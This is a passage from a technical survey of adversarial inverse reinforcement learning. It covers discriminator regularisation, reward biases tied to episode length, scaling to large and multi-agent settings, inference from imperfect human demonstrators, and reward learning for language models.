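The last two terms cancel only if the buffer matches the current policy. Suppose the demonstrator and the learner both choose the first of two actions 80% of the time, but half the buffer dates from when the learner chose each action equally often. Then μ is 0.65 for the first action and 0.35 for the second, and exp f is 0.98 and 0.11 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The recovered preference for the first action is nearly 9 to 1, when it should be 4 to 1. Fu and colleagues mix in samples from the previous 20 rounds, which causes the same kind of error, but a smaller one, because those policies resemble the current one.

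This may partly explain why rewards learned with SAC transferred badly in Zhang and colleagues' tests. For imitation alone, SAC learned faster than PPO on four simulated robots and came close to the demonstrator's performance. Zhang and colleagues also tried TD3, which has no entropy bonus, but the policy's gradient vanished. Off-policy training is therefore a good way to reduce interaction with the environment when the goal is to copy behaviour, but for a reusable reward the evidence still favours PPO, even though it needs millions of steps.

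### When the discriminator is too accurate

The learner gets useful guidance only while the discriminator makes some mistakes. A large network trained on few demonstrations can memorise them, and it then gives a D near 1 to every demonstrated step and near 0 to every step the learner takes. The updates to f shrink as D's errors do, so the reward stops improving. The remaining differences in D between the learner's steps are largely accidental, but they can still produce large differences in log-odds. D values of 0.0001 and 0.00001 are both confident rejections, and their log-odds differ by 2.3, slightly more than those of 0.5 and 0.9.

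One remedy is to slow the discriminator down, as Zhang and colleagues did by updating the policy several times for each discriminator update. Another is to smooth the discriminator's output. Kostrikov and colleagues did this with a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in output between similar inputs and so makes it harder for the network to draw a tight boundary around each demonstrated step.

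Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, compared such remedies by training more than 500,000 agents. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the network can stretch its input, worked best overall. The gradient penalty was only slightly worse, as were two standard methods from supervised learning, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay (keeping the network's weights small). On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well without any of these regularisers. Without them, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

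Images give the discriminator many more ways to succeed without learning anything about the task. Suppose someone films the demonstrations in the morning and the learner practises in the afternoon. The shadows alone then distinguish the two sets of images, and the best discriminator rejects everything the learner does, however well the learner performs. More data would not help, because the shadows would still differ. Matching the recording conditions removes this cue. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* mentions a more general remedy, an information bottleneck, which restricts how much information about the input can pass through the discriminator.

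Irrelevant differences between the demonstrations and the learner's behaviour can also cause problems when the inputs are not images. Orsini and colleagues used recordings of people operating a simulated robot hand to open a door and hammer a nail. People pause to think, and the operators decided when they had finished, but the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so it could not reproduce their timing. On these tasks, smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger regularisation all helped. Hiding the actions from the discriminator also helped, possibly because the learner had to make the same movements at a different speed.

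### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

In many tasks, an episode can end early, for example when a walking robot falls over. Standard implementations implicitly give zero reward after the end. GAIL is often used with the reward −log(1 − D), which is never negative, so the learner gains by prolonging the episode, whereas the alternative log D is never positive and encourages the learner to end it.

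Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 is half of the steps each of them takes, so the best discriminator gives it a D of 1/2. The step to the goal is half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so its D is 2/3. The step back never appears in the demonstrations, so its D is 0. With the reward −log(1 − D), these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the direct route returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44, so the learner earns more by looping back even when the discriminator is the best possible.

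AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, and it heavily penalises the step back. But early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so most rewards are negative. If D is 0.1 at every step, each step's reward is about −2.2. Without discounting, the robot gets a total of about −220 for walking 100 steps and −11 for falling over after five, so it learns to fall.

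Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by letting the discriminator also score what happens after an episode ends. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end of the episode and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, which appears in both the demonstrations and the learner's data, so the discriminator can learn whether ending at that point resembles the demonstrator's behaviour. Adding a constant k to every reward, including those in the absorbing state, then adds k/(1 − γ) to every return, regardless of when the episode ends. With the same change, the unknown constant in AIRL's recovered reward would therefore not affect which policy is best.

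Orsini and colleagues confirmed that this bias affects benchmark results. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on tasks where good behaviour leads to longer episodes, but it lost this advantage when they added one. Much of its apparent success at imitation had come from its bias towards longer episodes.

### AIRL's design choices in the large comparison

Orsini and colleagues randomly varied more than 50 design choices across ten tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of performance among the runs that used it, which is roughly the best result a researcher could expect from trying 13 random settings of the other choices.

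They tested three parts of AIRL separately:

| Part of AIRL | Effect on imitation |
|---|---|
| Log-odds reward, log D − log(1 − D) | Best with demonstrations from trained programs, worse than −log(1 − D) with human ones |
| Current policy's log π in the discriminator | Clearly harmful, mainly because it worked badly with SAC |
| Shaping term h | Little effect |

The log-odds reward probably does worse with human data because the divergence it minimises has no upper limit. A perfect discriminator gives an infinite penalty for any step that the demonstrator never takes. This is reasonable when the learner can match the demonstrations exactly, but the learner could not match the human ones. The divergence behind −log(1 − D) is bounded, so it tolerates some mismatch. However, the study had only two tasks with human data.

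As Orsini and colleagues acknowledge, Fu and colleagues added log π and h to make the reward recoverable. The study instead measured how quickly and how well the learner imitated, so its results do not show that these parts are useless. They do show that comparisons between algorithms need care, because rescaling the inputs often changed performance more than switching the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and the best way to rescale them varied from task to task.

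### Many states

Neural networks let AIRL run on very large state spaces, but they do not guarantee that it finds a good reward there. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study how much data any method would need in environments where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in a short list of known features. This structure makes ordinary reinforcement learning possible even with infinitely many states.

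Restricting the environment with features is not enough for finding the full set of rewards that explain a demonstrator. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrated actions needed still grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the learner can ask what the demonstrator would do in any state. The features don't restrict the demonstrator's choices, so the learner may be unable to infer its choice in one state from its choice in another.

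They therefore change the question. Instead of finding every reward that fits exactly, their algorithm CATY-IRL takes a proposed reward and estimates how close the demonstrator comes to the best possible return under it. In linear environments, the data this requires does not depend on the number of states. When the states fit in a table, the number of exploratory episodes must be at least proportional to

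(H³SA / ε²) × (S + log(1/δ))

where H is the length of an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. CATY-IRL matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. In a large table, doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the cost.

This is encouraging for anyone who already has good features, but it does not apply directly to AIRL. AIRL has to learn its features, and it assumes a demonstrator who makes random mistakes, whereas Lazzati and colleagues assume an optimal one. CATY-IRL also does not resolve the ambiguity, because many different rewards can pass its test.

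The largest real-world application does not use adversarial training. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road network with 200 million states, over 600 times as many as Ziebart and colleagues used for Pittsburgh. The map gives the dynamics exactly, so the system can compute its predictions by planning and needs no discriminator. The engineers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each one. They also compressed the road graph, for example by merging a segment that has only one exit with the segment it leads to.

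The Google Maps method also shortens the planning. Maximum entropy IRL works backwards from the destination in repeated sweeps, and normally needs at least as many sweeps as there are segments on the longest of the shortest routes. The Google Maps method needs fewer because it starts from the value of the best route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds with little computation. It then allows for random choices only in the next H steps and assumes the best route after that. A larger H takes more computation, and an unlimited H gives the full maximum entropy model.

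On a test set of cities, this method predicted 50.3% of driving routes exactly, compared with 50.1% for the full maximum entropy model with the same form of reward. The maximum entropy model predicted only 45.2% with a simple linear reward, so most of the gain in accuracy came from the more flexible reward, and the planning method mainly made training practical.

Learning a reward also has a practical advantage for Google Maps. With S states and A actions, a policy for every destination would need parameters proportional to S²A, while a reward needs only SA. Google can compute the reward of each road segment once, store it, and answer each request with a fast route search. Robots seldom have an exact map of their dynamics, so this success is weak evidence that AIRL would work at a similar scale.

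### Many agents

With several agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The usual solution concept, Nash equilibrium, assumes that nobody makes mistakes, which conflicts with the maximum entropy model. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose an alternative in which the agents repeatedly take turns to revise their actions. In a one-step game, agent i chooses according to

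P(aᵢ | the others' actions) ∝ exp(λ rᵢ(aᵢ, the others' actions))

where λ sets how reliably it picks the better action. After many turns, the joint choices settle into a stable distribution, which serves as the model of the demonstrators. Its full likelihood is intractable, so Yu and colleagues multiply together each agent's probability given the others' actions. They prove that maximising this product leads to the right answer with unlimited data. In practice, every agent gets its own AIRL discriminator and its own reward.

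"Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its method, MA-AIRL, on games with two or three agents. In one game, three agents had to cover three landmarks. The demonstrators scored −43.2, MA-AIRL −47.5, a multi-agent version of GAIL (MA-GAIL) −52.8, and random agents −391.3. In a two-agent communication task, both MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL scored almost as well as the demonstrators.

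Training gets harder with more agents, partly because of the critics, the networks that estimate each agent's future reward. MA-AIRL gives every agent a critic that takes all the agents' observations and actions as input, so both the number of critics and the size of their inputs grow with the number of agents. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (2020), Jeon, Barde and colleagues introduce MA-DAAC, a method that lets agents share parts of the critic and reuses old experience. With an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each of the other agents, the number of parameters grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

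The tests used 8, 12 and 16 agents. Half were towers, which cannot move but can send messages guiding the other half to their destinations. The table gives the improvement in imitation over MA-GAIL on the paper's scale, where zero means no improvement.

| Agents | Demonstrations | MA-AIRL | MA-DAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 21.5 | 46.7 |
| 8 | 200 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 50 | 6.5 | 41.2 |
| 16 | 200 | 3.5 | 8.1 |

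MA-DAAC's advantage was large when demonstrations were scarce and mostly disappeared when they were plentiful. It also learned much faster than the other methods at every group size. But when Jeon and colleagues trained new policies on the learned rewards, held fixed, performance fell as the number of agents grew. They also could not reproduce the close match between learned and true rewards that Yu and colleagues had reported.

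Their experiments also showed a conflict between scale and transfer. In large groups, discriminators given only one agent's data learned far more efficiently than discriminators given every agent's data. AIRL's reward transfers best when it does not depend on actions. But a discriminator that uses only one agent's observations and ignores its actions fails in a task where one agent's only job is to send messages. That agent's observation never changes during an episode, so the discriminator cannot distinguish a correct message from a wrong one. Giving the discriminator every agent's observations solves this, but such discriminators scale badly, and Jeon and colleagues left the problem open.

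### Training without the loop

Several recent methods try to avoid the instability of adversarial training. PIRO (2025) still alternates between updating the reward and the policy, but it has no adversary and limits how much each update can change the reward. NEAR (2025) first learns an energy function from the demonstrations, then trains a policy on it. The 2026 methods based on diffusion policies also learn the reward without alternating between reward and policy updates.

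Chen and colleagues train each part of LFIRL once, using the frozen output of the part before. After fitting Q to the diffusion policy, they need the soft value V, which would normally require an integral over all possible actions. They instead train a network to learn V from samples, using the fact that V is the only number for which exp(Q − V) averages to one over actions from a simple reference policy. They then learn the unknown offset in each state and the reward. Training requires no interaction with the environment but needs some recorded behaviour from the reference policy.

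Chen and colleagues measured training time in hours, with every method processing the same number of steps. LFIRL's times include training the diffusion policy.

| Task | AIRL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | LFIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maze | 1.38 | 6.88 | 9.76 | 0.43 |
| Largest maze | 6.88 | 10.88 | 13.33 | 1.80 |
| Kitchen | 9.55 | 13.72 | 18.42 | 1.87 |
| Pushing a block | 1.57 | 8.55 | 9.50 | 0.62 |
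| Turning a pen | 4.83 | 14.88 | 18.52 | 1.71 |

IQ-Learn and ML-IRL are not adversarial either, but they took longer than AIRL on all five tasks, so removing the discriminator does not save time by itself. LFIRL is fast because it does not improve a policy or refit its values after each change to the reward.

Ji and colleagues simplify the process further by using one network as both the diffusion policy and the reward. An ordinary diffusion policy outputs a direction in which to adjust an action. These directions may not be the slope of any single function, so they can imply circular preferences, with action 1 better than 2, 2 better than 3, and 3 better than 1. Ji and colleagues rule this out by having the network output one number, the energy, and computing the direction from its slope. This did not harm imitation on five simulated manipulation tasks, where the policy succeeded 93.8%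 of the time, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy.

LFIRL loses the correction that AIRL gets from its own learner's behavior. It therefore depends on demonstrations that cover the relevant actions well, and its performance fell when Chen and colleagues removed half or three-quarters of the demonstrations. Unlike AIRL, neither LFIRL nor Ji and colleagues' method separates a state-only reward from shaping.

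## What happens when the demonstrator is not optimal

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward. Value learning needs demonstrations from people, who forget things, hold false beliefs and plan badly. AIRL allows for errors, but its maximum entropy model treats them as random. If someone makes the same mistake every morning, AIRL can only fit it by learning a reward that makes the mistake look like a sensible choice.

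### A mistake read as a preference

Suppose the walker looks only one step ahead. The street is still worth 1 to her, the café 0 and the river path 2, but at home she compares only the street and the café. She goes by the café on 27% of mornings instead of 69%. An observer who knows the rewards of the street and the café, and assumes that she plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, solves for the river path's reward R. Her log-odds of choosing the café are −1, so 0.9R − 1 = −1, and R is 0. The observer concludes that she does not care about the river, and an AI system acting on this reward would have no reason to take her there. Observing her on more mornings would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

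She would behave the same way if she planned perfectly but did not know that the café leads to the river path. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of error, where the observer is wrong about which options the person was choosing between.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of the demonstrator harms reward inference, using simulated people whose true rewards they knew. They altered the equations for optimal planning to produce short-sightedness, optimism, an illusion of control and other biases. Treating a biased person as merely noisy was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess about the reward.

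### Why behaviour cannot separate values from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without further assumptions, an observer cannot learn from the data how a person errs. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

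For any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π when given that reward. For example, a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. Even a complete record of behaviour therefore rules out no reward. The walker may like the river and plan sensibly, have no preferences and follow a fixed routine, or dislike the river and reliably choose what she likes least. Watching her in more environments can resolve potential shaping but not this ambiguity, because each explanation can be extended to cover the new behaviour. Whatever an AI system then does on her behalf, some reward that fits the record gives it at least half the worst possible loss.

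The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the joint complexity of a planner and a reward by the length of the shortest program that generates both, and argue as follows.

1. Applying the planner to the reward produces π, and this takes very little code. No pair that fits the behaviour can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. Some absurd pairs need only a few lines of code beyond π. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that maximises immediate reward. These are among the simplest explanations.
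3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, leaves the behaviour unchanged. This also takes very little code, so the true reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
4. A realistic pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

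The fourth step is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The other steps depend on a "reasonable" programming language, since a language designed for the purpose could make any chosen pair short. But the third step alone is enough to make a preference for simplicity fail, because the observer cannot tell what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

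AIRL avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The argument shows that the data cannot justify this choice of planner, but not that the resulting reward must be wrong.

### Where the missing assumptions can come from

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They hope that a small set of these "normative assumptions" would let a machine make similar judgments. Even a weak assumption, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, implies that the walker is not systematically choosing what she dislikes.

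Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that assumptions about the demonstrator's bias need not be exact. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength inferred the reward much better than one who assumed the demonstrator's errors were random noise. Modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness was also better than modelling none.

A bias can even make behaviour more informative about the reward, if the observer models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. An observer who knew the planning horizon removed about half of the initial uncertainty about the three-step drivers' rewards, but almost none for the seven-step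 drivers.

The observer could also use other evidence, such as asking the walker whether she likes the river. But speech is also behaviour, so the observer must still assume something about how her answers relate to what she wants. Chan and colleagues point out that experimenters face the same difficulty when they try to check an inferred reward against a real person's. Still, it seems safer to assume that people usually answer simple questions sincerely than that they plan their lives nearly optimally.

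### Which errors are harmless

If some error in the model of the demonstrator is unavoidable, it matters which errors change the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this for three standard models (perfect optimality, maximum entropy and Boltzmann), assuming unlimited data. Like the maximum entropy model, the Boltzmann model makes better actions exponentially more likely, but it values each action by the return from acting optimally afterwards. The paper identifies when the inferred reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, and when it at least has the same best policies.

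| Assumed model | Errors that leave the ranking of policies correct | Errors that leave the best policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None, and the ranking is ambiguous even without errors | None |
| Boltzmann | Wrong noise level | Any, if every action is possible and the best actions are the most likely |
| Maximum entropy, as in AIRL | Wrong noise level | Some others, with no simple description |

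A wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the reward, although the scale matters once someone adds up rewards from several people.

The difference between the last two models can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the street is worth 1 and a park has three equally good paths, each worth 1.5. Without discounting, a Boltzmann walker compares 1.5 with 1 and goes through the park on 62% of mornings. The maximum entropy model adds log 3, or 1.10, to the park's value because it has three paths, so it would predict 83%. To explain the observed 62%, an observer using that model infers that each path is worth only 0.40 and concludes that the walker prefers the street.

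*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no criterion with a STARC distance, which ignores scale and runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. The results look worse by this measure, since rewards that are almost opposites can produce almost identical behaviour, and a tiny error in the observed policy can therefore reverse the inferred reward. For all three standard models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to a distance of about 0.5 between the true and inferred rewards.

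In these worst cases, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be large even when little is at stake. If the street is worth 1.8 and the river path 2, a walker with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between the routes. An observer who assumes 0.91 also infers indifference, but at 0.91 the walker's true reward favours the café route by 0.02. The distance between the two rewards is 0.5, because it does not depend on the size of that difference. The loss can be larger in other cases, since errors in the discount factor compound. For a reward 50 steps away, a discount factor of 0.91 gives 74% more weight than one of 0.90.

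Human discounting may not have the assumed exponential form. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so a one-day delay matters much more today than a month from now. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the behaviour of such people generally does not contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

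Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct tiny biases that ruin the inference, but these distort behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a stronger condition, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

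The condition requires the log-probability of every action to be a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, and c measures how strongly it curves. Roughly, as a parameter rises, an action's probability must not rise again once it has started to fall. Some simple navigation problems violate this condition.

They also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The only unknown part of the reward was the pad's position. Ten people played, and often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they did not allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then gradually shifted the observer's model of the player from near-optimal play towards this human policy. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved, and there was no sign that a small modelling error could be disastrous.

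These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data, and their experiments leave very little of that reward unknown. When only the river path's value is unknown, mistaking a discount factor of 0.89 for 0.9 changes the estimate from 2 to 1.98. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward, and acknowledge that restricting the set could remove some of the worst cases. AIRL restricts it to rewards that depend only on the state, but this helps only if the person's reward has that form.

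### Ranked demonstrations

A model of human error is unnecessary if someone can say which demonstrations are better. Brown and colleagues' T-REX method (2019) trains a reward on ranked demonstrations, using the probability

P(run 2 is better than run 1) = exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total learned rewards of the two runs. Training raises the probability of the given ranking.

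Suppose three demonstrators move a robot 2, 4 and 6 metres in the same time. AIRL would treat all three runs as examples of what to do and train a learner to reproduce the mixture. A reward fitted to the ranking of the runs can instead capture that further is better, and a policy trained on it may reach 10 metres. In tests on eight Atari games, with demonstrations from partly trained programs, T-REX's policies beat the best demonstration in seven.

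This works only if the trend continues beyond the data. If the runs also differ in how much the robot shakes, a reward for shaking might fit the ranking equally well. The person ranking the runs can also be wrong, but judging a result is often easier than producing it.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Large data sets often contain unranked demonstrations from people of unknown and varying skill. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, propose the LEOS-IL method for such data. They assume that all demonstrators mix steps from the same good policy and the same bad policy, and differ only in the proportion of good steps, α.

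The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each step. Suppose two demonstrators contribute equal amounts of data, and the proportion of good steps, α, is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. A good step is then nine times as likely to come from the first demonstrator as from the second, and the reverse holds for bad steps. If the values of α are known, the classifier's output therefore gives the probability that each step is good. The method starts with random values of α, scores the steps, re-estimates each α as the proportion of that demonstrator's steps that score above one half, and repeats. It then trains a policy with the scores as rewards, and keeps refining the scores as the policy generates new behaviour.

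The model fits the data equally well if "good" and "bad" are swapped and each α becomes 1 − α. This is a small practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with opposite rewards. Pan and colleagues solve it by asking an expert to check five steps, though they found that checking one worked about as well.

The experiments tested the method on simulated robots with six demonstrators, each contributing 5,000 steps. The good steps came from a fully trained policy and the bad ones from an early version of it. The table gives average returns for values of α from 0.1 to 0.9.

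| Robot | GAIL on all steps | LEOS-IL on all steps | GAIL on good steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1387.2 | 6084.6 | 5660.4 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3035.8 | 8751.2 | 9278.2 |
| Swimmer | 76.6 | 305.4 | 293.6 |
| Walker | 948.6 | 3959.2 | 3703.0 |

LEOS-IL did about as well as GAIL trained only on the good steps. ILEED, an earlier method that also estimates skill, assumes that unskilled demonstrators act at random. It scored only 1428.2 on the ant. In a harder test, every α was between 0.05 and 0.15. At first, only 43% to 79% of the steps that LEOS-IL labelled good were actually good, but refinement during training raised this to between 88% and 99.9%. LEOS-IL still far outperformed GAIL trained on all the steps, but on three of the four robots it did worse than GAIL trained only on the good ones.

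These demonstrators match the method's assumptions much better than people would. The method learns from differences between demonstrators, so it cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes equally often. If all walkers are short-sighted, the method will not identify their neglect of the river path as a lack of skill. Pan and colleagues did not test whether a new policy could learn from the final scores in a changed environment, so their results concern imitation rather than recovering a reusable reward.

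### Inferring beliefs together with preferences

Some mistakes come from false beliefs rather than poor planning. Suppose the river path is worth 2 to the walker, but she believes that half the time she will find it closed and gain nothing. The café route is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 to her, the same as if she were sure the path was open and valued it at 1. Her choices depend only on the product of the probability and the reward.

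Behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous even when the demonstrator's beliefs are known. Rawat and Rust point out that having to infer those beliefs as well adds unknowns without adding data. In the two-state example it adds four, one for where the demonstrator believes each action leads from each state. Methods such as AIRL, which learn from recorded transitions without modelling the dynamics, implicitly assume that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct.

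Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who could reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They placed some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, inferred how servers thought serve direction affected their chances of winning, and attributed the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. If they had assumed that the servers' beliefs were correct, they would have had to explain the same serves by a preference for certain directions.

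Other researchers estimate both parts at once by assuming more about how people think. Hoiles and colleagues (2020) model people who need effort to gather information, and infer how much effort along with the reward. In cognitive science, Baker and colleagues (2017) treat people as planners who may act on false beliefs, and infer what they believe and want from what they do. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on people with a limited ability to optimise, or on how to tell that limitation from a false belief.

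## Adversarial reward learning for language models

Since 2024, several groups have used adversarial training to learn rewards for large language models, with good answers as the demonstrations. Writing text is a simpler decision process than controlling a robot. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the text so far, including the question or instruction, and the action as the next token, which is a word or part of one. The policy is the language model, which already gives a probability for every possible token. The dynamics just append the chosen token to the text, so they are known and deterministic. From "The sky is", the action "blue" always leads to "The sky is blue". Since the new text contains both the old text and the added token, any reward for a state and an action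 can be written as a reward for the next state alone.

A run ends when the model produces an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit. Some methods use larger actions, such as a complete reasoning step or the whole answer.

### Why learn from example answers

The standard way to use example answers is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token in a reference answer given the tokens before it. This is the same as copying a demonstrator's actions. It works less well for models that reason in text before they answer, because reference answers seldom include the reasoning behind them. As Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) explain in *Escaping the Verifier*, the probability of an answer a to a question q is then a sum over every possible reasoning text z:

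π(a | q) = Σ_z π(z, a | q)

There are too many such texts to sum over. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by sampling reasoning from the model and rewarding the answer it reaches.

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can supply that reward by comparing the answer with a known result or running the code. Nobody has such a checker for a poem, a financial analysis or a grant proposal. The usual substitute is a reward model trained on people's choices between two answers, using the same formula that T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, object that comparisons are expensive and noisy, and that developers often cannot show private data to outside annotators. Good examples may already exist, for instance in the records of experienced customer support staff. The same two researchers reviewed the wider field in *Inverse Reinforcement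 Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

### Classifiers that learn style

A classifier trained to tell the demonstrations from the model's answers can provide the reward, but Sun and van der Schaar argue that it often learns to recognize style rather than quality. The demonstrations come from people or from a stronger model, whose choice of verbs and formatting differs from the learner's. These differences are enough to classify the answers, so a policy trained on the classifier's output would learn the style of the demonstrations.

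To fix this, they take both sets of answers from the same model. They fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. A perfect classifier's log-odds for an answer y to a prompt x would be log π_tuned(y | x) − log π_original(y | x). Choosing high-scoring answers therefore pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning already moved it.

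They tested this on requests from a public data set about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, 25,600 for harmlessness and 42,700 for helpfulness. The classifier stayed fixed and picked the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the picked answers beat the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers 68% to 18% on harmlessness and 93% to 3% on helpfulness, with the rest tied. Against answers picked by a reward model trained on human comparisons, they won 42% to 23% on harmlessness but lost 32% to 38% on helpfulness. This is a good result for a method that needs no comparisons, but GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers. The models were also small: GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness.

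Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead limit the classifier's inputs. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers that describe its helpfulness and harmlessness (as scored by another language model), its topics and its length. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products, so its coefficients show which properties raise the reward. The reward is log D, and the researchers refit the classifier as the policy changes.

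In the main test of PARED, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on these answers, beat the original model in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training with PARED raised this to 85.8%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward, reached 82.0% from the same starting point. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered the win rate to 73.8%, so the classifier had learned something useful from the demonstrations about how to weigh the properties. PARED without prior fine-tuning reached 72.1%.

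The classifier was much better at recognising demonstrations than at ranking answers from a single model. The answer it ranked highest out of 16 beat a randomly chosen one of the others in only 58.2% of decided comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues think this was partly because the 16 answers were so similar.

### A reward for each step of reasoning

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses AIRL's own discriminator to obtain a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, without paying people to label the steps. The state is the question and the steps so far, and the action is the next step. Training repeats the following cycle.

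1. The model answers each question several times. A checker identifies the answers with a correct final result, and these become the demonstrations.
2. The discriminator D = exp f / (exp f + π) learns to tell steps in the demonstrations from steps the current model writes.
3. Each step earns log D − log(1 − D), and each complete answer also earns 1 or 0 from the checker. The two kinds of reward have equal weight.
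4. The model's policy improves on both. For the checker's reward, it uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the average of several answers to the same question.

Since the demonstrations are the model's own correct answers, Bayes' rule shows what a perfect discriminator would measure:

log D − log(1 − D) = log P(correct | text up to this step) − log P(correct | question)

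If the model answers a question correctly half the time, and a step brings it to a point from which it succeeds 80% of the time, the step scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. AIRL-S therefore estimates the chance of passing the checker. It spreads a reward that the developer already had over the steps, and does not discover a new one. (The formula is only approximate in practice, because the demonstrations include answers from earlier versions of the model.)

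The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 160,000 questions. Its average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming rose from 48.9 to 57.5, close to the 57.0 scored by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy was 76.6% with the checker's reward alone, 79.4% with the step reward alone and 80.2% with both. On a smaller set of 83 problems, the figures were 54.2%, 57.8% and 59.0%, and the last two differ by a single problem. The run with only step rewards still needed the checker to select demonstrations.

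Jin and colleagues also reused the step reward to choose among 64 answers from other models. For one weaker model, this raised accuracy on the 500 problems from 28.6% to 46.6%. Choosing with three other reward models raised it to between 42.2% and 44.2%, so most of the gain came from having many answers to choose from. All the training and test tasks have automatic checkers, and Jin and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work.

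### A critic that compares answers

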